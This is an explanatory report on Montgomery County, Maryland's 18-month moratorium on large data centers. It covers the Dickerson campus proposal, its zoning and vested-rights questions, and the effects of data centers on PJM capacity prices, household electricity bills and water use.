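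An amendment had extended Glass's bill from six months to 18 before the committee met on July 22. Jawando's bill had no amendments. The committee treated 18 months as a compromise and advanced Glass's bill. The new length was closer to Jawando's 24 months than to Glass's original six. Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Committees Advance 18-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the Planning, Housing and Parks Committee approved the new version of ZTA 26-01 the same day.

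The full council passed the zoning amendment and then Bill 19-26 on July 28, each by 11-0, in front of a crowd of residents, many holding signs against data centers. Jawando and Balcombe supported Glass's bill, according to MyMCMedia. "We're not going to be twiddling our thumbs for the next 18 months," Jawando said. The new law replaced Elrich's order and runs until early 2028. The exact end date depends on when Elrich signed it.

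The zoning amendment now supplies the definition that the county code had lacked and sets the threshold at 25 megawatts. It counts demand that a site "is projected to have," so the county can act on a developer's plans before anyone installs a server. A company that proposed a 20-megawatt first phase on a site designed for 100 megawatts would have trouble arguing that it fell below the threshold.

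The council prohibited this use in every zone. The prohibition and the permit pause rest on separate powers, so if a court struck down one, a developer would still face the other. The zoning change does not cover smaller data centers, which fall outside the definition. The Banner therefore described the change too broadly when it said companies were barred from building data centers until the county decides where to allow them.

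### Jawando as county executive

Jawando faced Wells again in the general election on November 3 and won, according to Bixby's *Will Jawando wins race for Montgomery County executive decisively* (2026). He led by 78.9 percent to 20.7 percent with 123 of the county's 257 Election Day precincts reporting, according to Moderately MOCO's *Montgomery County Election Results 2026* (2026). Wells had opposed any moratorium, but Montgomery County is so heavily Democratic that her defeat is weak evidence of public opinion on data centers. More than 11 times as many people had voted in the Democratic primary for executive as in the Republican one.

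Jawando took the oath of office as county executive on December 7 and planned to release a program for his first 100 days that week (Shahzad, 2026, *Jawando sworn in as County Executive*). He had not yet taken any action on data centers as executive. His campaign page lists what he wants from the permanent rules: his three conditions from March, plus protection for the county's Agricultural Reserve, an assessment of each project's effects on its community, and strong standards before any new data center goes ahead.

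In one respect he has less influence over those rules than before, because he no longer votes on the council and a Montgomery County executive cannot veto a zoning text amendment. He can ask the council to introduce bills, sign or veto the ones it passes, and direct the department that issues permits. If the pause ran out before the council finished its work, he could try to order another one, as Elrich did, but he would face the same question about whether an executive has that authority.

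The council that will write the rules should be receptive. Six of its 11 members, including Mink and all three sponsors of ZTA 26-01, returned from the council that passed the pause unanimously, according to MOCO Feed's *Inauguration of the 21st Montgomery County Council* (2026). Elrich is one of the five new members, and he said in *Statement from Montgomery County Executive Marc Elrich on Will Jawando’s Election* (2026) that he looked forward to working with Jawando in that role. Glass and Friedson gave up their seats to run for executive.

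### What Jawando gained and gave up

Jawando's campaign page says he "led the successful push" for the moratorium. It describes his two-year bill and then the 18-month law without mentioning Glass, whose bill became that law. Jawando's proposal still influenced the result, because without it the council would have had less reason to go beyond the six months that both Glass and Elrich had chosen.

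He gave up six months of the pause, but that may not matter much because the zoning prohibition can outlast the pause. Jawando's bill had no comparable prohibition.

The size threshold was a larger concession, assuming that Jawando's own bill had none. The July law does not stop a 24-megawatt data center. The original version of ZTA 26-01 would also have confined data centers to industrial zones, but its replacement covers only the largest, so smaller ones apparently remain under the old rules. Advocates asked the county to regulate the smaller ones too, according to Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

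Jawando got what he wanted on pending projects. The law does not exempt Dickerson, which, at 360 megawatts, is more than 14 times the threshold.

| | Jawando's Bill 24-26 | Glass's Bill 19-26, as introduced | Elrich's order | Bill 19-26, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date (2026)** | Introduced May 12 | Introduced May 5 | Announced June 12 | Passed July 28 |
| **Length** | Two years | Six months | Six months | 18 months |
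| **What it stops** | Issuing building permits | Processing permit approvals | Accepting and processing permit applications | New data center permits |
| **Minimum size** | None reported | None reported | None reported | 25 megawatts |
| **Dickerson project** | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| **Outcome** | Not enacted | Extended to 18 months | Replaced by the July law | Runs until early 2028 |

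## Why did the Dickerson project matter so much?

Dickerson was the largest data center project proposed in Montgomery County, and it already had county approval. Atmosphere Data Centers, a California company, wants to build five data centers there, at a former coal plant on the Potomac River, with a combined 360 megawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use as much electricity as about 290,000 homes, and the county has roughly 400,000 households. A county hearing examiner approved data centers on the site in 2024 under rules meant for cable systems. But Atmosphere had no building permit, so the county could still stop the project or make it follow new rules.

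### The site and the plan

The Dickerson plant opened in 1959, and its three coal units could produce 588 megawatts, according to Nature Forward, an environmental group that campaigned for tighter data center rules. Its owner, GenOn, announced in 2020 that it would close the plant because of poor economics and the cost of meeting environmental rules. Terra Energy then bought the property and looked for a new use for it. Around four years ago, the company contacted the Sugarloaf Citizens Association, a local civic group, about a data center. "It hit us like a ton of bricks," board member Steven Findlay said in *'Another piece of the puzzle'* (Barnes, 2026).

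The retired power plant site at Dickerson has much of what a data center developer needs, including high-voltage lines, a river intake and land zoned for heavy industry. It is 11 miles north of the world's largest cluster of data centers, in Ashburn, Virginia. Atmosphere plans to connect to a fiber-optic network under construction for data centers in neighboring Frederick County.

Atmosphere's lawyers set out the plan in the *Petitioner's Statement in Support of Application and Statement of Operations*, dated May 26, 2026. The five data centers would look much like warehouses and stand up to 65 feet tall, about 2,500 feet from the nearest home. Atmosphere would build them in one phase, along with offices and storage buildings. It expects to employ about 250 people, with no more than 85 on site at once.

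FirstEnergy, the utility, would supply the campus from existing transmission lines next to it. Atmosphere would build a substation and pay for a FirstEnergy switchyard, the equipment that would connect the campus to those lines. The application doesn't list the cost of either. Other customers wouldn't pay for the switchyard, but they would still be exposed to any effect the campus had on regional power prices.

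River water would help cool the computers, and a well would supply water for drinking and restrooms. Diesel generators would provide backup power, with filters to catch soot and catalytic equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides.

The diesel generators may conflict with the site's 2024 approval. Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings' *Amendment to the Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision* (2024) calls for backup power from batteries, natural gas or a newer method. It bars diesel as the primary fuel "unless a requirement is demonstrated by the developer," and in that case the developer must install emissions controls. Sugarloaf Citizens Association (2026) overstated this condition when it told the council that Terra had agreed to no diesel generators. Atmosphere argues that diesel is the most reliable way to restore power instantly. An examiner would have to decide whether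 that argument shows a requirement for diesel or only the company's preference.

### Why the published figures differ

Published accounts give at least three sizes for the site, two for its power demand and four for its water use. Most of them describe different things:

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 758 acres (sometimes rounded to 700 or 750) | The whole former power plant property, which Terra Energy owns |
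| 110 acres | The parcel Atmosphere has a contract to buy; planning records list the project site as 104.46 acres |
| 170 acres | The size Atmosphere has advertised |
| 300 megawatts | The power capacity on Atmosphere's website in March 2026 |
| 360 megawatts | The capacity in more recent descriptions of the campus |
| 1,000 megawatts | Atmosphere's plans across future campuses |
| 69,300 gallons a day | Average water withdrawal, in the May 2026 application |
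| 500,000 gallons a day | The most the cooling system is designed to take, in the same application |
| 200,000 gallons a day | An earlier request, quoted in testimony to the council in February 2026 |
| 2 million gallons a day | The peak-day maximum in a 2025 application for a state water permit |

The 170-acre figure doesn't match any boundary in the application. It may come from Terra's earlier plan, which set aside up to 177 acres for data centers in two areas. Montgomery Planning's *REVISED DRC Schedule Tuesday June 2 2026* (2026) lists Atmosphere's project under the name of only one of those areas, Land Bay 3.

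The application does not give the campus's power demand. Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) took the 300-megawatt figure from the company's website, while Nature Forward and Data Center Map's industry directory entry, *Atmosphere Dickerson*, both give 360. The plan may have grown, or 300 megawatts may be for the computers and the other 60 for cooling and other equipment, a typical ratio for an efficient data center.

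The water figures matter more because the state has to set a limit, which would bind the company in a way that an estimated average would not. The campus would use an average of 69,300 gallons a day, but its design allows for up to 500,000 gallons on a hot day. That maximum comes from a February 2026 engineering report, so it may replace the 2 million gallons requested in 2025. The state permit was still pending in May.

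The average of 69,300 gallons a day is also surprisingly low for a campus of this size. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so evaporating all of it would remove roughly 175 megawatt-hours a day. A 300-megawatt campus at full power produces 7,200 megawatt-hours. On an average day, well over 90 percent of the heat would have to leave some other way, most likely through fans and air-cooled equipment. That is possible, but it weakens Atmosphere's argument that the campus will be quieter than others because it is water-cooled. The company has filed a noise study and says it will comply with the county's noise ordinance.

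The project would reduce the water lost from the river by much less than Atmosphere's comparison with the coal plant suggests. In a fact sheet quoted by Gordon (2026), a critic of the project, the company said it would use 900 times less water than the plant did. At 200,000 gallons a day, that implies the plant took 180 million. But a coal plant of that kind runs river water through once and returns nearly all of it, warmer than before, while Atmosphere expects 67 percent of its water to evaporate, according to the campaign page *Data Centers in MoCo*.

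### How a data center became a cable system

When Terra Energy applied on December 27, 2023, the county's zoning code had no category for data centers. It did allow a "cable communications system" in the heavy industrial zone as a conditional use. According to the planning staff's review, *Dickerson Power Plant, Conditional Use No. CU202413* (Beall and Butler, 2024), the permitting department's zoning staff confirmed that a data center fit this category.

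The definition covers structures for "storing, processing, or distributing" digital signals, which describes a data center well. But it also requires the system to distribute those signals by wire or cable to "subscribing members of the public." A cable television company plainly does that. A data center that rents its computing space to one large technology company meets this requirement much less clearly, though people may use a cable to reach that company's services.

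The poor fit between the cable rules and the project was apparent early on. In January 2024, *Dickerson/Terra Energy questions and notes* (2024), from the farmland campaign Montgomery Countryside Alliance (also known as Mo-Co Alliance), asked how the project could meet rules that referred to a county cable franchise and a cable communications plan. The hearing examiner, Kathleen Byrne, found that those rules did not apply because Terra needed no franchise and proposed no studios. The other rules for cable systems covered matters such as tower setbacks and offices in residential zones, and none limited how much electricity or water a data center could use.

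Terra still had to meet the general standards for every conditional use, including one against "undue harm" to the neighborhood. But harm that any facility of the same type would cause cannot justify a refusal by itself. Byrne, in *Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision*, accepted the planning staff's list of such effects, which included noise from backup generators and exhaust fans. Opponents therefore had to show further harm that was unusual for a data center or specific to the site, and Byrne found none.

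She approved the application on November 20, 2024. The plan had seven data centers, two in one part of the site and five in another, and the Planning Board only recommended approval. Nature Forward incorrectly says that the plan had two buildings and that the board approved it. Atmosphere proposes fewer data centers than Byrne approved, though its application does not compare the two plans' power demand.

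The project drew little opposition at the time. Caroline Taylor, the alliance's executive director, was the only member of the public to testify at Byrne's hearing. Speaking for her group and the Sugarloaf association, she said she was neither for nor against the plan but had "concerns," mainly about the river. She later agreed not to appeal, and Terra accepted the limits on diesel and a ban on using groundwater for cooling.

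### What the 2024 approval was worth

Terra had asked for a "general approval" that it could use to arrange contracts and financing, and planned to supply details later. Byrne ruled that the code gave her no power to grant one. She approved the two uses Terra had applied for, data centers and battery storage, but required a new application, with detailed plans, for any change to the site layout. She also required Terra to state whether the data centers would be cooled by liquid or air, because she thought the planning staff had assumed air.

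Atmosphere's lawyers later told the council that the 2024 approval "remains in effect," while Taylor called it a "conceptual approval" that Terra had wanted so it could sign leases. The lawyers are right that Byrne granted a real conditional use, which established that data centers could go on the site. But Taylor is right about its practical value, because it did not let anyone build Atmosphere's campus, and the company had to apply again.

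It also did not give Atmosphere a vested right, which is a right to build that survives a later zoning change. Maryland's usual test requires a valid permit followed by visible work on the land. The test comes from a 1969 case in the state's highest court, *Richmond Corporation v. Board of County Commissioners for Prince George's County*. In *Prince George's County v. Sunrise Development* (1993), the court held that a small amount of foundation work was not enough because people could not recognize it as the start of a building. Spending money on land, engineers and lawyers does not create a vested right by itself.

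Atmosphere was several steps from meeting that test. Before it could get a building permit and start work, it still needed approval of its amended conditional use and a forest conservation plan, and Terra had to release the land from an older zoning approval for the power plant.

This is why freezing permits can stop a project that already holds other approvals. During the freeze, the developer cannot take the last step that would protect the project from a zoning change, and the county can change the zoning in the meantime. Montgomery changed its zoning in July, and the prohibition took effect on August 17, according to Nature Forward.

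The council could have exempted pending projects, as local governments often do to be fair or to avoid lawsuits. The Sugarloaf association urged it not to, arguing that Atmosphere's plan differed too much from the one Byrne had approved. The group wanted a pause of six to nine months, during which planners could keep reviewing the project but not approve it.

### Would it add a million tons of carbon dioxide a year?

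The Chesapeake Climate Action Network (CCAN) made the project's emissions a central issue. Siglin (2026), a volunteer for its political arm, told the council in February that the campus would be responsible for about a million tons of carbon dioxide and methane a year. He based this on 300 megawatts of electricity from the regional grid:

300 megawatts × 24 hours × 365 days = about 2.6 million megawatt-hours.

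A million tons spread over that much electricity comes to 0.38 tons, or about 760 pounds, per megawatt-hour. PJM's published averages for its grid in recent years are roughly 700 to 850 pounds, so CCAN's estimate is reasonable for a campus running at full power all year.

Siglin described his figure as reflecting "full capacity and typical utilization," but those are different assumptions. The same emissions rate would give about 750,000 tons if the campus averaged 75 percent of 300 megawatts, and 1.2 million tons if it ran at a constant 360 megawatts. The true increase could also be higher than an estimate based on the average rate, because grid operators usually meet extra demand by running gas or coal plants harder, and nuclear plants already run close to full output.

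CCAN's director, Mike Tidwell, compared the million tons to the emissions of 200,000 cars, or five tons per car, which is close to the Environmental Protection Agency's figure for a typical car. He also said the campus would raise the county's emissions by 12.5 percent. That is close to the 12 percent implied by the county's last inventory, which counted about 8.6 million tons for 2020. Montgomery County has promised to eliminate its net emissions by 2035, and one campus could cancel much of its progress.

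Most of this carbon dioxide would come from power plants elsewhere in the region, not from Dickerson. A photo caption in the Southern Maryland Chronicle was wrong to say the project would add it to "Montgomery County's air." For the same reason, blocking the campus would do little for the climate if the developer built the same thing in Virginia, on the same grid. CCAN's figures support requiring clean power better than they support keeping data centers out of the county. Tidwell himself made his claim conditional, telling Megan Sayles of the AFRO newspaper that the million tons would follow "without a clean energy commitment."

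Atmosphere has not committed to using clean energy. Its website mentioned small nuclear reactors as a future possibility, but those would take years to license and build. Siglin said that leaders of both Terra and Atmosphere had told his group they wanted to do the right thing, then repeatedly declined to commit to any level of clean energy. He noted that Google had signed at least 170 contracts for clean electricity for its data centers. But Google is one of the world's richest companies, while Dickerson would be Atmosphere's first data center, according to Taylor.

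### Atmosphere's case

In a letter and testimony to the council, Atmosphere's lawyers, Wallace and Cirner (2026), supported most of the stricter zoning standards the council was then considering. They asked for permission to use metal fences out of public view and to keep security lights on at night.

The lawyers also made a request that would have mattered more. The council's draft required a data center to avoid harm to rivers, streams and wetlands, or reduce it as far as practicable. The lawyers proposed requiring only compliance with existing county, state and federal laws. They argued that the draft was too vague for an examiner to apply fairly, which is a reasonable concern. But Atmosphere already has to obey existing laws, so its version would have added no protection.

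The company's best argument for the project is its site. The land is industrial, and its neighbors include a gas-fired power plant and the county's trash incinerator. The project would reuse the coal plant's river intake and would not take treated drinking water for cooling. Few places in the county could fit a data center this size so far from homes. Atmosphere's chief executive, Chuck McBride, called it "Montgomery County's most appropriate location for a data center campus" in a statement to The Banner, and he may well be right. But the choice of site doesn't settle how much river water the campus should take, what should power it or whether it should have diesel generators, and the county had no rules on those questions.

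Wallace and Cirner also called a moratorium unfair. Atmosphere began preparing its plans right after the 2024 approval and first submitted them to county planners in early December 2025, more than a month before council members introduced their zoning measure. It had hoped for a hearing by the end of the summer. The lawyers warned that a pause would "significantly delay and quite possibly derail" the project. The warning is plausible because Atmosphere had not finished buying the land. But the company chose to proceed under a 2024 decision that required further approval, and under Maryland's vested rights rule, a developer bears the risk of a change in the law until construction begins.

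### The appeal and the November hearings

The Banner reported that Atmosphere appealed Elrich's six-month pause in July to the county's Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings, which had approved the site in 2024. Nature Forward says the appeal went to court. Elrich told reporters that the pause was "not an effort to block a data center" but an attempt to make sure the county handled such projects properly.

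According to Nature Forward, Atmosphere argued that the county had "impermissibly" changed its mind about what counts as a cable communications system. The argument had some basis, because the permitting department and Byrne had both accepted that classification. The classification allowed Atmosphere to apply for approval, but it did not guarantee a permit or prevent the council from rewriting the code.

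The outcome of the appeal is unconfirmed. A victory would now be worth little, because the council's July measures would still block the project.

The county had also scheduled November 12 and 13 hearings on Atmosphere's application. Whether they took place is unconfirmed, but an examiner could not lawfully have approved a 360-megawatt campus while the zoning code prohibited it. Barnes reported on September 30 that the proposal was on hold.

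## Would new data centers raise household electricity bills?

New data centers would probably raise household bills, but a pause in one city or county can do little about it. Data centers have helped push up the price that households throughout the PJM region pay for power plant capacity, and most of those data centers are outside Maryland. Keeping the Dickerson campus off the grid might save a household about $2 a year on the capacity part of its bill. A pause does more to protect residents from the cost of substations and lines near a project, though a 2026 state law is meant to make data centers pay for those.

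A new data center can raise other people's bills in three main ways. PJM has to pay for more power plants to be ready at peak demand, transmission companies have to build high-voltage lines, and the local utility has to enlarge its substations and wires. Different rules determine who pays for each.

### Capacity prices

PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce and also for promising to be available when demand peaks. It buys these promises, called capacity, at auction, normally three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every plant whose offer is accepted gets the same price, apart from local differences. PJM charges the companies that supply homes and businesses according to their customers' demand at the peak, and those companies pass the cost on to their customers.

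A data center pays for its own capacity under these rules. But its demand can force PJM to accept more expensive offers, which raises the price for everyone. This can happen years before the data center opens, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts.

For the year that began in June 2024, capacity cost $28.92 per megawatt per day in most of the region and $73 in the BGE zone, which covers Baltimore and much of central Maryland. Utility Dive reported the jump that followed in the July 2024 auction, and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the later prices:

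| Auction | Year covered, from June | BGE zone | Most of PJM | PJM's estimate without the price cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025–26 | $466.35 | $269.92 | – |
| July 2025 | 2026–27 | $329.17 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| December 2025 | 2027–28 | $333.44 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| July 2026 | 2028–29 | $325.00 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

Prices in the last three auctions all reached a cap that PJM had agreed on with the region's governors and federal regulators. PJM estimates that the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, instead of $16.4 billion. The cap covers four auctions, so it should expire after the next one.

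The BGE zone has not had a separate price since the 2024 auction. In that auction, PJM did not count two power plants near Baltimore, Brandon Shores and Wagner, as supply, even though it wanted them to stay open for reliability. Synapse Energy Economics, a consulting firm working for the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, calculated that counting them would have cut the regionwide price to $163.46, according to S&P Global. PJM has since begun entering such plants in the auction at a price of zero, which is probably the main reason the BGE premium disappeared.

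Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, compares the actual auction results with what they would have been without data center demand. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimates that data centers account for $6.3 billion, or 38.2 percent, of the July 2026 total cost, and $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent, of the total over the last four auctions.

The monitor's annual report for 2025 found that data centers raised the cost of the July 2025 auction by 82.1 percent over what it would have been without them (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). That increase is about 45 percent of the auction's actual cost, so the two reports agree despite the higher figure.

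Much of this demand doesn't exist yet. PJM's forecast for the July 2026 auction included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand, up from 7,927 megawatts in its forecast for the 2024 auction. About three-quarters of the newer figure is growth that PJM added to its ordinary forecast.

PJM's own rules are another cause of the high prices. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) call the auction's design and PJM's modeling "the main culprit" and estimate that modeling errors alone cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. Their explanation and the monitor's can both be largely right. When supply barely covers demand, either counting more plants or removing data centers would lower the price. These effects overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

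### What a household pays for capacity

Suppose a household uses 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 megawatts, when demand on the grid peaks. The average Maryland home draws about 1.25 kilowatts over the year, but it uses much more on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on. At the latest price, its capacity would cost:

0.003 megawatts × $325 × 365 days = about $356 a year, or $30 a month.

At the old price of $28.92, the same household would have paid about $32 a year. The actual charge is a few percent lower after PJM's adjustments. A home that uses 5 kilowatts at the peak would pay proportionately more.

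The same calculation with the BGE zone's 2024 price gives $511 a year, but households there did not pay that much. When a zone has a higher price than its neighbors, PJM gives its suppliers credits for the cheaper capacity they import. BGE's zone imports most of what it needs, so the credits were large. The credits and the separate price both ended in June 2026, so households saved much less than the fall from $466.35 to $329.17 suggests, if they saved anything.

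Data centers would add at most $136 a year to this household's bill, which is 38.2 percent of $356. The actual figure would be lower because the monitor's $6.3 billion includes capacity that data centers would buy for themselves. At $325 per megawatt-day, their 21,470 megawatts would cost about $2.5 billion, leaving $3.8 billion for other customers. That is 27 percent of what those customers pay, or about $100 a year for this household. The true amount depends on how many of the forecast data centers open. If few do, other customers will have to pay for more of the capacity PJM bought for the data centers.

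A separate figure supports this range. Utility Dive (2026), citing the monitor, reported that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price from January through July 2026. That comes to about $115 a year for a home that uses 11 megawatt-hours annually. The $10.48 covers only capacity costs, and the monitor believes data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs.

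### Who pays for lines and substations

PJM decides which major transmission lines the region needs. Federal rules spread half the cost of the largest lines across all of PJM according to each zone's peak demand, and assign the other half to the zones that use those lines most. Utilities then collect the money from their customers, so Maryland households can pay part of the cost of a line that serves data centers in Virginia.

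Households can also pay for shorter, local transmission lines. In 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted $4.3 billion in transmission work approved the year before to connect data centers in seven states on the PJM regional grid, including Maryland. Utilities were passing those costs on to customers in general because the work counted as part of the shared grid.

Transmission has contributed little to the latest jump in prices. In the first half of 2026 it cost $19.88 per megawatt-hour, only 5.6 percent more than a year earlier. But new lines take years to build, and customers then pay for them over decades, so the lines being planned today will affect bills later.

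A large customer usually pays for local substations and wires that serve only its own site. Maryland's Public Service Commission decides how to divide the cost of upgrades that other customers also use. Households are most at risk when a utility builds for a data center that uses less power than planned or never opens, because the utility still has to recover its spending.

BGE has assured its customers that large users will pay for what they need. That promise is useful if it covers shared upgrades and projects that fail, but BGE cannot extend it to capacity prices because it doesn't set them.

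### Why else BGE bills have risen

BGE expected the 2024 auction to add about $16 a month to the average residential bill from June 2025. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel warned in *Immediate reforms needed to protect customers from next generation capacity market auction* that many customers' annual bills would rise by hundreds of dollars.

Maryland's residential electricity prices were already rising before the high capacity prices reached customers' bills. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, the average price rose from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to about 18 cents in 2024, an increase of more than a third.

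One reason bills have risen is the cost of BGE's own network. In December 2023 the Public Service Commission allowed BGE to raise its electric and gas delivery revenue by about $408 million over three years, more than half of it for gas. Many BGE customers get gas and electricity on one bill, so some of the increase they noticed was for gas. In *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*, a guide that CCAN Action Fund republished, DeMarco attributes the increase to capacity prices, record distribution costs and two cold winters in a row.

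The weather was especially important in early 2026. The monitor's figures show that PJM's wholesale price rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

| Part of the wholesale price | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | 61% |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | 34% |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | 3% |
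| Everything else | $1.73 | $2.32 | 2% |
| **Total** | **$76.16** | **$114.50** | |

Energy, the electricity itself, averaged $155 in January and less than $50 in each month from March to June. That pattern suggests winter cold and fuel costs mattered more than data centers, which run all year. Data centers do raise energy prices by adding to demand, but the monitor has not estimated that effect here.

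### Forecasts for Virginia and the wider region

The best-known forecast of household costs comes from Virginia. In December 2024, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which conducts studies for the state legislature, found that data centers were paying their full share of costs under existing rates. It still expected their growth to raise other customers' bills, because Virginia would need so many new power plants and lines. A typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation.

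JLARC's estimate does not apply directly to Maryland because Dominion owns power plants and charges its customers for them, while BGE and Pepco, the main utility in Montgomery County, buy electricity from the market. But the finding that data centers can pay their full share and still raise everyone's bills applies in Maryland too.

The monitor's later figures suggest that data centers are raising costs sooner than JLARC's 2040 date might imply. The household in the example above would pay $8 to $11 a month because of data centers, counting only capacity costs.

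Growing demand may also hold bills down, because a utility with spare equipment can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have smaller price increases over the previous five years. But PJM has little spare capacity. Its July 2026 auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target and attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades.

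### What the Utility RELIEF Act changed

Maryland's main response is the Utility RELIEF Act, which Governor Wes Moore signed in May 2026. It expands a tariff, or set of rates, that the legislature created in 2025 to make very large customers cover the costs they impose on the grid. According to DeMarco, the tariff originally applied to customers of at least 100 megawatts whose average demand was at least 80 percent of their maximum. The new law lowers those thresholds to 25 megawatts and 60 percent, so it covers a 25-megawatt data center that averages 15 megawatts.

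Maryland can set the rates that its utilities charge, but federal rules decide how much each zone pays for PJM's regional lines, including those built for data centers in other states. Governor Moore's claim that data centers would "finally be forced to pay for any grid upgrades that they require," reported in E&E News' *Maryland’s governor signs energy package, swipes at utilities*, is therefore too broad.

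Supporters expect the act to save the average household at least $150 a year. Much of the early saving comes from cuts to EmPOWER, the state's energy efficiency program, so the figure doesn't show how much households would save from higher charges on data centers. Critics say the EmPOWER cuts will cost customers more later.

The act also offers faster connections to data centers that bring new clean capacity. A data center whose new capacity covers 80 percent of its peak demand earns a gold rating and moves ahead of others waiting to connect. One that covers 100 percent earns a platinum rating, which guarantees a decision on its application within 12 months and lets it pay for its own substation, as Atmosphere plans to do at Dickerson.

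This could protect households from high capacity prices better than the tariff does, since a data center that adds as much capacity as it needs does little to raise auction prices. But the program is voluntary, and it rewards clean capacity rather than clean energy. Batteries count, even though a data center could charge them with electricity from gas plants and run on ordinary grid power for most of the year. Baltimore Fishbowl was therefore imprecise in describing the perks as a reward for "zero-emissions energy."

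Another provision requires utilities to pass on to data centers any costs that PJM assigns to them through its capacity auctions. This may soon matter because PJM wants to make a special purchase of power supplies, known as the backstop, to fill the shortage from July. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) says the aim is to charge the large users responsible for the shortage.

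PJM cannot bill data centers directly, so it has to collect the money through local utilities and other suppliers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel objected that PJM's first plan would send the costs to zones where other customers might end up paying them. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved only part of that plan in September because of concerns about who would pay. PJM filed a new version on October 29 and hopes to start buying in March 2027.

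The Maryland law should help if the data centers open, but if PJM signs 15-year contracts to supply data centers that nobody builds, a utility will have no data center to bill.

The law also doesn't undo the general rise in capacity prices. Households pay for that rise through their own capacity charges, and PJM never assigns the cost to data centers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep that pledge under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

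### How much a local pause could save

Will Jawando argues on his campaign page that Virginia's data centers are "driving up energy bills" for families in Montgomery County. A group of Maryland legislators made a similar point about data centers outside the state in a letter posted in Mike McKay's *Maryland Legislators Urge Utility Leaders to Address Rising Energy Costs*. Data centers in other states do raise capacity prices in Maryland, but because the states share a market, a local pause can lower those prices only to a limited extent.

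Dickerson's 360 megawatts equal 1.7 percent of the data center demand in PJM's latest forecast. If its effect on prices were proportional to that share, blocking it would save the household in the example about $2 a year. Blocking a 10-megawatt data center, the smallest that Baltimore's ban covers, would save about 6 cents a year. People in Ohio and New Jersey would save as much as people in Montgomery County.

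Even $2 is too high an estimate for the latest auction. The price was at the cap, and PJM's shortfall was 19 times Dickerson's demand, so removing the campus from the forecast would have left the price at $325. Once the cap expires, one project could raise the price by more than its share of demand if supply is still tight. But Maryland households would save almost nothing if the developer built elsewhere in PJM.

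Many local refusals together could make a difference. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM, argued that the "worsening climate for local approvals" and PJM's stricter checks on new projects could significantly lower the next demand forecast. It noted that Exelon, which owns BGE and Pepco, had cut its estimate of "high probability" projects from 18,000 megawatts to 11,000. That 7,000-megawatt reduction is slightly larger than PJM's entire shortage, though the letter did not attribute it to local moratoriums.

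Forecasts have continued to fall. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the backstop purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 after utilities lowered their estimates (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Granting that request could save Maryland households far more than either local pause.

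Baltimore has one stronger reason to worry about capacity prices. The area that contains the BGE and Pepco zones cannot import enough power in certain emergencies, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). A large data center in the city could help bring back a separate, higher price for the BGE zone, especially after Brandon Shores closes. Local households would then bear more of the cost, and a local ban would do more to protect them. This argument is weaker for Dickerson because FirstEnergy, whose zone is outside that area, would supply the campus.

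The pauses can also prevent spending on local equipment. With no large data center in Baltimore, BGE has no reason to build a substation for one, and its customers cannot end up paying for the substation if the owner abandons the data center. This protection matters most for data centers between 10 and 25 megawatts, which Baltimore's ban covers and the state's special tariff does not. Montgomery County's pause starts at 25 megawatts, so it mostly stops projects that the tariff would cover anyway. A 20-megawatt data center in the county would be subject to neither the pause nor the tariff.

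The pauses also give PJM time to settle who will pay for the backstop, and the Public Service Commission time to put the new state law into practice. A data center that connects after both are done is less likely to leave its costs with other customers, so the delay may be worth more to households than the small change in capacity prices.

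## What would data centers do to water, air and nearby neighborhoods?

A local council has more control over water use, generator exhaust and noise than over regional power prices, because the first three depend on where and how a data center is built. Data centers now take about 1 percent of the Washington area's water, but their use jumps in hot weather and could grow more than fivefold by 2050. Their diesel generators emit a small fraction of what their permits allow, although a cluster of data centers can pollute nearby neighborhoods as much as a power plant. Baltimore's leaders argued that the harm would fall on majority-Black neighborhoods. Their fear is reasonable, but the best study of generator pollution, from Virginia, linked exposure to income and education but not to race.

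### Cooling with water or air

Evaporative cooling removes the servers' heat by evaporating water, usually in a cooling tower, so the operator has to keep adding more. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator also drains some of the remaining water, usually to a sewer. An air-cooled data center needs little water because it uses fans, often with refrigeration equipment that works like a very large air conditioner.

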